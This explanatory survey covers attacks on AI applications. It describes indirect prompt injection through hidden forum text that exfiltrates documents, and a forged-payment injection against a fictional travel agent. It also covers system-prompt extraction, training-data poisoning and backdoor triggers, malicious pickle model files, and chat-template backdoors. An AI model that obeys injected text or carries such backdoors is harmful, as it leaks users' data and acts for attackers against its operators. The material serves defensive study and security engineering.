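# Attacks on AI-enabled applications: how data, models, tools and memory are compromised, and which trust boundaries fail

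## The parts of an AI application and the boundaries between them

An AI-enabled application is software in which a language model's output shapes what users see or what the software does. The model takes in a sequence of tokens (words and pieces of words), predicts the next one, and repeats this until it has generated a reply. By itself, it only produces text. Developers make it useful by connecting it to resources such as a company's documents, a mailbox, a code repository or the web, and by letting its output trigger other software.

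The same connections give attackers a way in. Anyone who can write to a place the application reads can try to steer what it does next, often without needing a password or a flaw in the ordinary code. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) traces the best-known technique, prompt injection, to September 2022, when the programmer Simon Willison gave it that name. Early attacks mostly made chatbots give replies their owners did not want. By early 2026, researchers had used the technique against production systems to copy private files, run programs on a victim's computer and operate smart-home devices.

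A failure is an attack only if an attacker causes it. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes an assistant that is asked to email Mike about a project and picks the wrong Mike. That mistake may leak as much information as an attack would, but it is a different problem because no attacker will look for another weakness after the developers fix the first.

### One request from start to finish

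A company might connect an assistant to its staff's email and shared documents. An employee then asks it to find the renewal date in the contract with the printing firm and send that date to Dana.

The assistant's developers have already written a system prompt, standing instructions covering the assistant's purpose, the tools it can use and what it must not do. The application places the employee's request after this prompt. Both are now in the context window, the single sequence of tokens that the model reads before each output.

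The contract is still missing, so the application searches the company's documents for passages relevant to the request and adds the closest matches to the context window. This is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The documents are often stored in a vector database, which keeps a numerical summary of each passage so that a search can match on meaning instead of exact words. The search may well return other text along with the contract, such as last month's email from the printing firm or a comment that a contractor left on a shared page. People outside the company wrote some of that text, and it is now in the same sequence as the developers' instructions.

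The model then produces an output, which in a simple application is the answer. In an agent, the model chooses a sequence of tool calls towards a goal. Its output may be a request for another search, whose results are added to the context window before the model runs again. Díaz and colleagues point out that each turn of this loop gives malicious data another chance to take over.

To send the email, the model produces a tool call, a structured output that names a tool and fills in its parameters, here the recipient and the text. Other software executes the call, typically with permissions the employee has delegated to the assistant. Many applications reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In the US National Security Agency's guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), the application passes the user's words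 to the model, a client library turns the model's structured request into a protocol message, an MCP server matches the message to one of its registered tools, and the tool's result returns by the same route. The company that built the assistant may not have written the server or the tool. Some agents also load skills, which are stored packages of instructions, sometimes with code, for particular kinds of task.

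Long-term memory is information that an application stores in one session and supplies to the model in later ones. For example, the assistant may record that Dana manages the printing contract, and next month this note may appear in the context window of an unrelated request.

In the last step, the application converts the model's reply for display, often from Markdown, a simple notation for headings, links and images. If the reply contains an image, the employee's browser may fetch it from whatever address the reply gives, which sends a request to an outside server. That request is an egress channel, a route by which information can leave the application. It is easy to miss because the employee only has to read the reply to trigger it.

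### Six boundaries

A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes between parts that should not be trusted equally. The printing-contract request depended on six of them. At each one, the people who build or run one side tend to rely on something the other side does not provide.

| Boundary | What crosses it | Wrong assumption on the sending side | Wrong assumption on the receiving side |
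|---|---|---|---|
| Model supplier to application | A trained model, or access to one | The developers will limit what a manipulated output can set off | The model has no hidden behaviour and always ranks the system prompt above other text |
| Outside content to context window | Emails, web pages, documents, comments | Only people will read this, and they will judge it for themselves | Retrieved text is information and cannot act as an instruction |
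| Tool supplier to application | Tool descriptions, code, results | The application will check all of these before relying on them | A tool that passed review once will stay as it was |
| Model output to tool | A tool call with its parameters | The tool will refuse anything the user did not want | A well-formed call expresses the user's wish |
| Session to stored memory | Facts, preferences, summaries | Later sessions will treat the entry as a mere note | Whatever is in memory came from the user |
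| Application to outside network | Web requests, messages, images in a reply | Showing a reply sends nothing out | A request from the user's browser is one the user meant to make |

Users can easily go on trusting a tool supplier after their reasons for doing so no longer hold. NSA observes that an MCP server a user has already approved can often change what it does, or what data it reaches, without asking for consent again. NSA also warns in the same guidance that when one agent's output becomes another agent's input, the second agent may treat passive content from the first as an instruction.

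These boundaries are harder to police when the model has more freedom to direct the work. NVIDIA's *Agentic Autonomy Levels and Security* sorts systems into four levels. At level 0, a request leads to a single call to a single model. At level 1, it leads to a fixed chain of calls. At level 2, the model's output can send the work down different branches, but an analyst can still list every possible path. At level 3, the model can freely call tools, loop and revise its own plan, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the number of steps.

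A higher level makes a system less predictable, but not necessarily more dangerous. NVIDIA attributes most of the risk to the tools. A level 3 agent with no sensitive tools may be fairly safe, and so may a sensitive tool in a fixed chain, provided that untrusted text cannot reach it. Once untrusted text enters a system, everything downstream of it is untrusted too, which at level 3 can mean the whole system.

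### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is attacker-written text that a model follows as an instruction. It is direct if the attacker enters it as the application's user, and indirect if it arrives in content that the application reads. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C gives an example from recruiting. An employer uses a model to score CVs against a job's requirements, and one candidate hides a line in their CV that tells the model to approve it for interview. The candidate needs no access to the employer's system, because the scoring instruction and the CV reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and current models enforce no security boundary within it.

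A direct injection usually affects only the attacker's own session, whereas a single page poisoned for an indirect injection may compromise every user whose application retrieves it. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares the threat lists of the US standards institute NIST, the research organisation MITRE and the software-security foundation OWASP, and finds that the distinction between direct and indirect injection is one of the few things they have in common.

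Their own definition is more exact. The context is C = ⟨s, u, d⟩, where s is the system prompt, u the user's message, and d everything the model should treat purely as data: retrieved documents, tool outputs, web pages, stored memory. The attacker inserts a text x into u (direct) or into one segment of d (indirect), and searches for the x that brings

Pr[Judge(R, O) = true]

as high as possible. R is the model's response, O is the attacker's objective, and Judge is a fixed test of whether R achieves O in breach of the application's rules. The definition uses a probability because the same input can produce different outputs on different runs. For the same reason, experiments on these attacks report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a stated test in which the attacker achieves the goal.

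Model suppliers publish an order of precedence for the text in a context window. Damianakis and Psounis, summarising several vendors' documents, place the provider's and developers' prompts near the top and the user's message in the middle. In their summary, tool outputs, retrieved documents, web pages, uploaded files and automatically extracted memories have no authority. Lower-ranked text should not override higher-ranked text, however official it sounds. Suppliers can train a model to follow this order, but training does not guarantee that it will, and an injection works when the model departs from the order.

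A jailbreak attacks the safety training that makes a model refuse certain requests, such as one for instructions for building a bomb. The same text can also make an application break its owner's rules, but that alone is not a jailbreak. If a customer gets a support chatbot to recommend a competitor, for example, the chatbot has broken only its owner's rules, because the model was not trained to refuse such a request.

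The hijack occurs when attacker-supplied content begins to determine the model's output or actions. Planted text can sit in a mailbox for months before it hijacks the model, if it ever does.

### Dividing an attack into stages

Because the planting, the hijack and the harm can be far apart, two groups have adapted the kill chain from ordinary computer security. A kill chain lists the stages of an attack; Lockheed Martin published the best-known one. An attacker must succeed at several stages in a row, so defenders can stop the attack by blocking any step it depends on, even when an earlier defence has failed.

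NVIDIA's *Modeling Attacks on AI-Powered Apps with the AI Kill Chain Framework*, from September 2025, divides an attack into five stages. In "recon", the attacker investigates which routes lead into the model, which tools and libraries the application uses, where its filters are and what it keeps in memory. In "poison", the attacker puts malicious input where a model will process it. Prompt injection is the usual method, but NVIDIA also includes tampering with training data and altering images so that a model misclassifies them. "Hijack" begins when the model ingests this input and its output starts to serve the attacker. In "persist", the malicious content is saved somewhere that lasts, such as the session history, a user's stored memories, a shared database or an agent's plan. "Impact" is the harm outside the model, such as a changed file, a payment or data sent out of the system. The framework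 adds a loop for agents, "iterate/pivot", in which the attacker uses the hijacked model to poison further sources, rewrite the agent's goals or fetch new instructions on each pass.

Brodt and colleagues use the word promptware for prompts that behave like malware, and they divide an attack into seven stages. In initial access, the malicious prompt enters the context window. Privilege escalation means jailbreaking the model so that it does what it would otherwise refuse to do. In reconnaissance, the prompt makes the model report which files, tools and other agents it can reach. Persistence keeps the prompt active beyond a single use. Command and control is a channel through which the attacker can keep changing the instructions. Lateral movement spreads the attack to other agents, users or devices. Actions on objective are the theft, fraud or damage that the attacker wanted.

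The two lists overlap a good deal, but they use "reconnaissance" differently. In NVIDIA's list, a person does it before the attack, and a defender can hinder it with access control, terse error messages and monitoring for suspicious probing. In the promptware list, the compromised model does it after the attacker has gained entry. That may be why Brodt and colleagues found no defences for reconnaissance when they sorted published defences by stage. NVIDIA's "poison" stage also includes tampering with training data, which the promptware list leaves out because promptware acts only on a model already in use.

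Real attacks don't follow either list exactly. Brodt and colleagues warn that attackers may skip stages, merge them or carry them out at the same time, and they offer the chain as "a tool for structured thinking, not a rigid taxonomy". None of the thirty-six attacks they analysed went through all seven stages. A shorter essay by Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026), also titled *The Promptware Kill Chain*, describes an attack with no reconnaissance or command and control, in which researchers used a malicious calendar invitation to make Google's assistant stream the victim's video over Zoom.

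The stages are more useful as a checklist for a particular application. Suppose the same planted text gets into two assistants, and only the first has long-term memory and can send money. Both are "vulnerable to prompt injection", but the attack can do far more harm through the first, and checking each stage reveals this difference.

### A forum post that leaks another user's documents

NVIDIA illustrates its stages with a hypothetical RAG application that answers questions from a company's documents. The example has no real victim or test result, but it combines techniques that researchers have used on real products.

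The attacker starts by reading the application's documentation, which suggests that the database holds valuable material behind access controls. The attacker then probes the application and finds that it also collects comments from a developer forum, that its web page allows style changes that might carry data out, and that the application does not strip certain invisible Unicode characters. This last flaw makes ASCII smuggling possible, in which the attacker writes text in characters that the model reads but the screen does not show.

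The attacker writes a forum post that looks normal to a human reader but contains an instruction in invisible characters. The instruction is to encode the documents in the context window and put the result into Markdown that points to the attacker's server. An automated process collects the post and stores it in the vector database with everything else.

The post has no effect until another user asks a question about its topic. The search then returns the post along with internal documents that the attacker could not open, and the application puts them all in one context window. The model follows the hidden instruction and writes the encoded documents into its reply. When the user's browser displays the reply, it sends a request containing the documents to the attacker's server. The post stays in the database, so a similar question from another user can trigger the attack again.

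The theft went through two boundaries, the one where outside content enters the context window and the one where the application meets the outside network. The attacker did not have to defeat the access controls on the documents, and the theft needed no state-changing tool or long-term memory. The system's sequence of steps is fixed, which makes it a level 1 system, so the iterate/pivot loop plays no part. The events also didn't follow the order of the stages, because the post was already in persistent storage before it hijacked anything.

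NVIDIA proposes defences along the whole path of the attack, without measurements for any of them, and some would protect more than others. Filtering out invisible characters and scanning forum posts for injections make it harder to plant the instruction, but the attacker can reword the text and try again. Handling forum text and internal documents in separate model calls would protect more, because the call that contained the hidden instruction would have had no internal documents to encode. Removing web addresses from replies, or having the browser refuse to contact unknown domains, would stop data from leaving by this route even if the model were completely hijacked. A log of the sources behind each answer would not have prevented the theft, but it would help the company find and delete the post, and the attack can recur until that happens.

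## How attackers learn what an application reads, runs and remembers

The attacker in NVIDIA's forum-post example had done most of the work before writing any hidden text. Before attacking almost any application, an attacker similarly has to find out which outside content reaches the context window, which tools the model can call and with what parameters, what the application stores, and which filters could block the attack.

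### Where the facts come from

Attackers can learn some of this from public sources. Product documentation describes features and data sources, and anyone can read the code and known flaws of an open-source component. NVIDIA also describes attackers provoking errors in the hope that the messages will reveal the underlying software. Attackers can find agents through search indexes, public registries and chat clients embedded in web pages, according to Zenity Labs' *Mapping the AI Attack Surface Before You Touch It*.

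Attackers already search for AI systems on a large scale. Zenity Labs' *Threat Actors Are Already Scanning For Your AI Deployments and Middleware* describes two campaigns that the security firm GreyNoise recorded with decoy servers between October 2025 and January 2026. One campaign catalogued servers that offer language models. The other probed AI-related functions for a way to make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. Both looked for exposed servers, so they provide little evidence of how often attackers question an assistant about itself.

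Attackers can often learn about an application by questioning its assistant, which takes little effort. Akamai, which sells a firewall for AI applications, put plain, single questions to chatbots on more than 170 websites. It got useful answers to 85% of its prompts about what the assistant could do and 40% of those about what it had to refuse. Assistants said yes to 54% of the prompts asking whether they could search documents or a knowledge base.

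Only about 11% of the replies to Akamai's questions about connected tools confirmed that the assistant had any. Akamai counts 45% of the replies as successful, but only 24% of those confirmed a tool. By the same calculation, about a fifth of the assistants asked indicated that they could take in material from systems such as support tickets, where an attacker might plant text. No reply confirmed that an assistant held confidential data, although Akamai judged from some assistants' stated tasks that they must have access to it.

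An undefended agent can give a fairly accurate list of its tools when questioned. A chatbot's account of itself can also be wrong, so it helps to test an agent whose tools are known. SANS Institute's *Interrogators* (2025) used a program that asks an agent about its general abilities and then about the tools behind each one. In 19 of 20 runs, the program found both tools of a deliberately vulnerable banking agent. After the researcher added Gmail tools through an MCP server, the program found the first nine tools in every run but one of the later tools in only 45% of runs, probably because he had capped the questioning at five rounds. In 20 runs against an agent with no tools, the program never reported any.

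*Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents* (2026) applies the same method to the data behind an agent's search tools. Its attack, ToolSiphon, reconstructs that data by sending queries through the agent's public interface. If the data is private, the attacker has stolen it without needing a further attack.

### When the injected text asks the questions

NVIDIA puts reconnaissance before the attack, while Brodt and colleagues put it after entry, because they have different attackers in mind. An attacker who has chosen a target can study it first and write an injection to fit, but one who hides text on a public web page may not know which applications will read it.

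In the second case, the injected text has to make the model report what it can access, where the application could store an instruction for later, and which harmful actions are possible. The answers determine the next step while the attack is running.

Brodt and colleagues call this stage optional, since many attackers write for an application they already know. They mark it in only one of their thirty-six cases, an August 2024 demonstration called APwT, in which a prompt probed its host application and its actions depended on the results. For now, the probing a person does beforehand seems to matter more. It is also easier to spot because it takes place in the attacker's own sessions, whereas injected text probes from inside a victim's session, where restricting who may use the application does not help.

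### An unpaid flight

In *From Recon to Free Flights*, Akamai researcher Amit (2026) describes an attack on Varda, a fictional AI travel agent. The attacker wants to book a flight without paying, which depends on careful preparation. Varda's main agent talks to customers and delegates to two others, one that researches trips on outside websites and one that retrieves company documents. Three MCP servers handle flights, payments and email. In a normal sale, Varda finds a flight, calls the payment tool and then calls the booking tool.

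The attacker first tries to learn Varda's rules by asking what must happen before it confirms a booking and noting how it words its refusals. The answers are close to a paraphrase of the system prompt. One rule is that Varda must not confirm a booking without a successful payment on record.

The attacker then maps the tools and learns that the booking tool needs two identifiers, one for the flight offer and one for the payment transaction. To see what a payment record looks like, the attacker makes a legitimate booking and asks Varda to show the payment tool's output, which has six fields, including the amount, the status and a transaction number. Finally, the attacker looks at how Varda stores and refers to its records, and finds that flight offers expire. The attacker therefore needs a price and an offer identifier from a fresh search before forging the payment record.

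After this preparation, the attack takes only a few messages. The attacker searches for a flight and asks for the offer's identifier, which the interface hides but Varda reveals on request. The next message imitates conversation history, with a fake payment result that has the right price and an invented transaction number, followed by a fake reply in which Varda acknowledges the payment. When the attacker asks for the ticket, Varda finds the fake payment result in its context window and calls the booking tool. The flights server receives a valid offer and a transaction number in the right format, and confirms the booking.

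The flights server never looks up the transaction number in the payments database. Its developers assumed that the agent had already verified the payment. Amit recommends adding the lookup there, but the server should also confirm that the payment matches the offer and amount, and that no other booking has used it. Otherwise, the attacker could reuse the genuine transaction number from the legitimate booking.

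Amit gives no success rate and could not have measured one, because the agent is fictional. The scenario assumes that Varda's model will treat text typed by a customer as tool output. Suppliers train their models to distinguish the two, so a real model might well not make this mistake. But if it does even once, nothing on the flights server will catch it.

### A retailer's search field

The day before Amit's post, another vendor, Rein Security, published claims about a retailer's live shopping assistant, which SecurityInfoWatch's *Retailer's AI Shopping Assistant Found Vulnerable to Five-Stage Exploit Chain* summarises. Rein's researchers first used the assistant's product comparison feature, which could retrieve outside websites, to bring in content they controlled. They then found that the app's search field had weaker filtering than its chat box, which made it a better place to inject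 instructions. In the third stage they obtained internal prompt text and details of the assistant's tools. In the fourth they built an input that, they say, ran code in the agent's backend environment. In the fifth they found Google Maps keys in the mobile app's decrypted traffic, which looks more like a separate flaw than a consequence of the first four stages.

Varda's attacker learned everything by using the service as a customer would. Rein's researchers also ran the retailer's app in an Android emulator and decrypted its traffic, which revealed how requests travelled through the retailer's servers to a cloud search service. Instructing the model not to disclose this route would not have hidden it. The two systems also failed at different points. Varda's flights server relied on the agent to have checked a payment, whereas the retailer protected one entrance to its assistant more carefully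 than another.

Rein reported the flaws to the retailer on 13 March 2026 and said they were still unfixed on 16 July. It withheld the retailer's name for legal reasons, which makes the claim of code execution hard to check independently. The two vendors disagree about which defences companies should buy. Amit recommends server-side checks together with monitoring of the application's traffic, which Akamai sells. Rein argues that a gateway inspecting prompts and replies misses the tool calls in between, and that companies need to watch what the agent does. Neither account includes measurements that would show which approach works better.

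### How much of a system prompt leaks

Researchers have measured system-prompt extraction more thoroughly than any other part of reconnaissance. The first attacks asked a model to repeat its instructions. By 2024, methods included PLeak, which optimises its requests on a substitute model, and Raccoon, which uses a catalogue of handwritten requests.

*Just Ask* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier attacks, including the Raccoon catalogue, with an agent that chooses among 28 kinds of approach. The agent favours approaches that have worked but still tries those it has used less. Each result was scored by how close its meaning was to the real prompt, with 1 as a perfect match. Given three attempts at a known prompt, Raccoon did much better against DeepSeek V3, the easier target, scoring 0.950 to the agent's 0.752. Against GPT-4o, adapting to the target helped only a little, with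 the agent scoring 0.727 and Raccoon 0.701.

Their most striking claim is a 100% success rate against 41 commercial models, but they had no real prompt to compare with for most of them. They counted an extraction as successful if a model's answers to repeated and varied questions agreed closely enough. Only 2% of the results were verbatim, and 68% contained little beyond the model's identity and general guidelines about being helpful and harmless, which a model might recite whatever its prompt contained. Eleven of the models named the wrong developer, and six of those never gave the right one, so a model's answers can evidently be consistent but wrong.

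The tests against known prompts are more informative. Anyone can find the prompts for two coding assistants, Google's Gemini CLI and OpenAI's Codex CLI, in their source code. The agent's reconstructions scored 0.872 for Gemini CLI and 0.671 for Codex CLI. Zheng and colleagues also planted prompts in four frontier models and tried two defences: a plain instruction not to reveal the prompt and a detailed description of known extraction methods.

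Li, Lin and colleagues (2026) also tested a plain instruction in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*. They added a second measure, the share of a prompt's structural keywords (such as task terms and behavioural limits) that the attacker recovers. Their attack rebuilds a prompt section by section, using what it has already recovered to shape the next request.

| Test | Measure | No defence | Plain instruction | Description of attacks |
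|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues, four models | Similarity | 0.719 | 0.676 | 0.587 |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o | Similarity | 0.814 | 0.726 | not tested |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o | Keywords recovered | 49.9% | 14.6% | not tested |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the plain instruction has almost no effect. The two studies roughly agree on similarity, which fell by 6% and 11%, but keyword recovery fell by 71%. Keywords are probably closer to what an attacker needs, since Varda's attacker had to know a specific rule and specific parameters. Similarity can also be high when nothing useful has leaked. An older method scored 73% on similarity against one agent that operates a PC, without recovering any keywords.

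The drop to 14.6% may not last, however. Li and colleagues point out that none of the attacks they tried was designed to get past a defence. An adaptive attack, one revised to counter the particular defence it faces, would probably recover more.

Prompts are harder to extract from modern applications, even those without a defence. Li and colleagues found that extraction became less accurate as prompts grew from about 100 tokens to more than 4,000. It was also less accurate when the application showed users only its final answer. Their own method recovered 4% to 77% of the keywords when tested against six agents that operate phones, browsers and PCs.

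They also tried to measure whether a stolen prompt helps with a later attack. Prompt injection against the GPT-4o chatbot succeeded 13.33% of the time without an extracted prompt and 76.67% with one, but the researchers also changed the wording of the injection when they added the prompt. Injections using the output of an older extraction method, which had recovered only 0.34% of the keywords on average, still succeeded 40.67% of the time, so much of the gain may come from the new wording. A test with the new wording and an irrelevant prompt would help to separate the two effects.

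### Hiding prompts and tool names

Secrecy makes an attacker's work harder. If one added sentence can protect most of a prompt's keywords from a standard attack, there is little reason to leave it out. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (2026) describes stronger defenses, including checking the output for signs of leakage and using numerical prompts that steer the model without containing readable text.

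Defenders can also look for an attacker's pattern of queries. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) tested a detector called AdvGuard against two attacks that refine each query using earlier replies. Without a defence, the attacks had exact-match scores of 0.73 to 0.95. AdvGuard reduced the leakage substantially, though the test used small open models, including the long-obsolete GPT-2. A detector like this also warns the operator that someone is probing the application, which is useful even if the prompt contains nothing sensitive.

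But these defences protect only the text of the prompt, and an attacker can often work out the rules from the application's behaviour. Varda's attacker never needs to see the system prompt, because a travel assistant has to tell customers that they must pay before it can issue a ticket. Attackers can also find tool names in app traffic, open-source code or documentation. Once one attacker publishes these findings, others can use them without doing their own reconnaissance.

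A permission check that ordinary software makes when the model calls a tool works even if the attacker knows the application's details. If the flights server matched each booking to an unused payment, it would refuse a booking with a forged payment record even if Varda's owners had published the system prompt, the tool list and the exact format of a payment record. Without that check, an attacker who learned these details by questioning Varda could use a forged record to book a flight.

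## Poisoned training data and tampered model files

Varda's attacker had to mislead a model that worked as its supplier intended. An attacker can also compromise a model before any application uses it, by poisoning its training data, altering its weights (the numbers it learned in training), or tampering with the files that people download to run it.

Poisoning the data takes the least access to the model, because the attacker only has to write text that the supplier will later collect. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, suppliers use huge amounts of text from the public web, so they have to trust whoever wrote it or filter it. In fine-tuning, which teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, they use much smaller datasets and often get examples from contractors. An attacker would have to be one of those contractors or tamper with their work. Poison in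 training data lasts longer than a poisoned document in a RAG database, because deleting the text after training does not change what the model has learned.

To alter the weights, the attacker needs a copy of the model and enough computing power to train it further. Anyone can download an open-weight model, fine-tune it on poisoned examples and upload the result. Users of the new version have to trust whoever modified it last, who may have no connection with the company that first trained it.

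An attacker can tamper with a model's files without training anything or changing the weights. They can add code that runs when the model loads, or rewrite the small program that assembles the prompt. Users have to trust everyone who has repackaged the files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) separates malicious code in model files from poisoned weights because they need different defences. Malware scanners can look for malicious code, but poisoned weights are only numbers, with no code to scan.

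### Getting poison into web data

Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, described two ways to poison training data taken from the web, whose size had given suppliers some reason to think they were protected. One exploits datasets that are lists of web addresses, from which each trainer downloads the content separately. Some of the domains expire before the trainer downloads the content, so an attacker can buy one and put new content at an address already on the list. The trainer then downloads different content from what the people who compiled the list saw.

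The other method uses the timing of Wikipedia's snapshots, the periodic copies that many datasets take their text from. An attacker edits an article shortly before the snapshot. Volunteers may undo the edit within minutes, but the snapshot keeps the poisoned version.

### How a model learns a backdoor

A backdoor is behaviour trained or built into a model that appears only when a trigger is present. Training a language model repeatedly adjusts its weights to make the next token in each example more probable. If a trigger phrase is followed by a certain response in enough examples, training makes that response more probable after the phrase.

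An attacker who controls fine-tuning data can make the link more exact with matched pairs. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *ToxScreen*, built some of their test backdoors this way. In one, a harmful question with the word "pls" attached is paired with a harmful answer, and the same question without "pls" is paired with a refusal. The questions are otherwise identical, so the model can predict the right response only by using the trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, write the result as a conditional rule:

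p(y | x) = p_t(y | x) if x contains the trigger T, and p_b(y | x) otherwise.

Here x is the input, y the output, p_b the model's normal behaviour and p_t the attacker's. The model's weights implement this rule without any explicit code for it, and researchers have begun to trace how. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines an 8-billion-parameter model whose makers planted a harmless backdoor. A nine-token Latin phrase switches the model's output from English to French. In the first 10% to 20% of the model's layers, several attention heads (components that carry information between positions in the text) read the Latin tokens in order and combine them into a single signal at the last position.

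A trigger can be a writing style or a topic as well as a strange phrase. Hughes and colleagues also trained models that respond to a style of slang, or that turn negative whenever a particular person comes up. Ordinary testing usually misses a backdoor with an unusual trigger because none of the test prompts contain the trigger.

### The 250-document study

Researchers used to describe poisoning attacks by the percentage of training data that the attacker controlled. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether that percentage determines an attack's success. They trained models of 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double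 that amount. For each of these eight configurations, they inserted 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random positions in the training data. They trained three models for each version, 72 in total.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger string and then 400 to 900 random tokens. The goal was to train the model to produce gibberish after the trigger. To test whether it did, the researchers compared the perplexity of its output with and without the trigger on 300 prompts. Perplexity is higher when text is less predictable, and an increase of 50 indicated visibly degraded text.

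The increase exceeded 200 at every model size with 250 documents, but the attack failed with 100. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training data for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the 13-billion-parameter model.

If attackers needed to control a constant percentage of the training data, larger models would be harder to poison. Matching the smallest model's 0.0035% in the largest model's data would take about 5,400 documents, and reaching the 0.1% that an earlier study assumed would take about 155,000. With a near-constant count, the attacker needs 250 documents for either model, and a larger training set offers more places to put them. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate by Carlini and colleagues that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia, or about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training dataset, which is far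 more than 250 documents would contain.

"Near-constant" is a fair but imprecise description. The researchers tried only three numbers of poisoned documents, so the threshold lies somewhere between 100 and 250 and could move within that range as models grow. That change would still be small next to the more than twentyfold increase in clean data. They suggest that larger models learn from fewer examples, which offsets the dilution.

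The pattern also held for other backdoors. The researchers resumed training a half-trained 6.9-billion-parameter model and taught it to switch from English to German. The attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on. The researchers then fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to answer harmful questions when a trigger was present. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference.

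These experiments don't show that 250 web pages can make a frontier model do something harmful. The pretraining attack produced gibberish, which is a nuisance, and the largest model had 13 billion parameters. Harmful behaviour appeared only in the fine-tuning experiments, where the attacker needs access to a much more closely controlled dataset. The researchers also put the poison straight into the training data, bypassing a supplier's filters, and did not test whether a pretraining backdoor would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. The backdoor in the language-switching model slowly weakened when they continued training it on clean data.

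### From gibberish to commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) directly tested whether poisoning survives later training. They trained three models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then used only clean training to turn each model into an agent that operates a computer through typed commands. The attacker's goal was to make the agent download and run a script from the attacker's server.

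Some poisoned documents imitated chat transcripts in which an assistant sees the trigger and replies with the command. Others stated the rule in ordinary prose, for example in a note about a routine software fix. The prose versions generally worked better, and they are harder to filter because they have no chat formatting to search for.

The researchers used two kinds of trigger. One was a rare string of characters, which the attacker would have to plant somewhere the agent reads. The other was any file path containing the name of the AI company Anthropic, which could appear on the victim's own machine without further action by the attacker. After all the clean training, the prose poison produced these success rates:

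| Model size (parameters) | File path as trigger | Rare string as trigger |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 4.0% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 10.5% |

Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each prompt and counted a success if any attempt produced the command. An agent that succeeds in only about 8% of attempts on average could score 92.7% on this measure. They argue that the measure suits a deployed agent because it meets the trigger many times, which is reasonable for a trigger as common as a file path. Even the 10.5% overstates the threat from a rare string that the attacker can plant only once or twice.

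The backdoor was well hidden. On prompts without a trigger, the poisoned models produced the command at most 0.06% of the time, and they scored within a point of an unpoisoned model on general ability tests.

At 0.1% of the training data, the attacker supplied about 100 million tokens, over 200 times as many as in Souly's 250 documents. The largest model still produced the command at least occasionally at 0.0005%, or about 500,000 tokens. A small amount of poison can therefore plant a harmful action, though much less reliably than it plants gibberish.

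Later training can deactivate some backdoors. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes a backdoor that made a model comply with harmful requests. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples used in fine-tuning, about 90 of 4,500, gave a success rate above 90%. Clean preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, then deactivated the backdoor. Hu and colleagues used similar preference data and found almost no effect on their backdoor, probably because preference data about harmful requests contains nothing about which command to run when a file path appears.

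It is also unclear whether larger models are more at risk. They were in Hu's experiments, although all three models are small by current standards. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) reports the opposite for poison that has no trigger and shifts a model's preference between two names. After fine-tuning, a 65-million-parameter model kept about 40% of the shift, while models of 709 million and 1.3 billion parameters kept under 15%.

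### Files that run code when loaded

Attackers who can get someone to download a tampered model file don't need to poison the training data. Many developers save models with pickle, a Python format that stores instructions for rebuilding an object, and those instructions can include calls to other programs. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) describes an attack that inserts a command at the front of a model file. When a developer loads the model, the command deletes the files on the developer's machine, even if the model never generates any output.

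Attackers have used this on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. *The Art of Hide and Seek* (2025) notes that researchers have found many malicious repositories there, and that the site scans pickle files using lists of allowed and forbidden operations. These lists are incomplete. In February 2025, The Hacker News reported that malicious models on the site had used a broken pickle file to evade detection, an incident *ShadowPickle* (2026) cites. A broken file can still run an attacker's code because the loader follows instructions in order, so code at the front can run before the loader reaches the fault.

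Scanners still miss some attacks. *DITTO* (2026), which presents a pickle scanner, tested existing scanners with seven files that ran their code but escaped detection by using complicated loading routes.

A safer approach is to use a format that cannot contain instructions. A Safetensors file stores only arrays of numbers and their names and shapes, so a program that loads it has nothing to execute. This removes the need to recognise every dangerous operation. The format doesn't protect against a backdoor in the numbers or malicious code in other files that come with the model.

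### Tampered chat templates

One of those other parts is the chat template, a short program that turns a conversation into a sequence of tokens in the exact format the model was trained on. It marks which text came from the developers, the user and the model. The template runs every time the model does, and users rarely read it.

*Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Hofman and colleagues, 2026) showed how an attacker can put a backdoor in a model's chat template. The paper used GGUF, a format that packs the weights and the template into one file. The attacker downloads a legitimate model, adds fewer than ten lines to the template and uploads the modified file. The new lines check the user's latest message for a trigger phrase. If they find it, they insert the attacker's instruction at the top of the context window, ahead of the developers' system prompt. Otherwise the template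 behaves as before.

Unlike an ordinary prompt injection, this instruction appears where the model has learned to give text the most authority, so the model can obey the attacker while behaving as it was trained to. A filter that inspects user messages or retrieved documents will miss the instruction because the template adds it afterwards.
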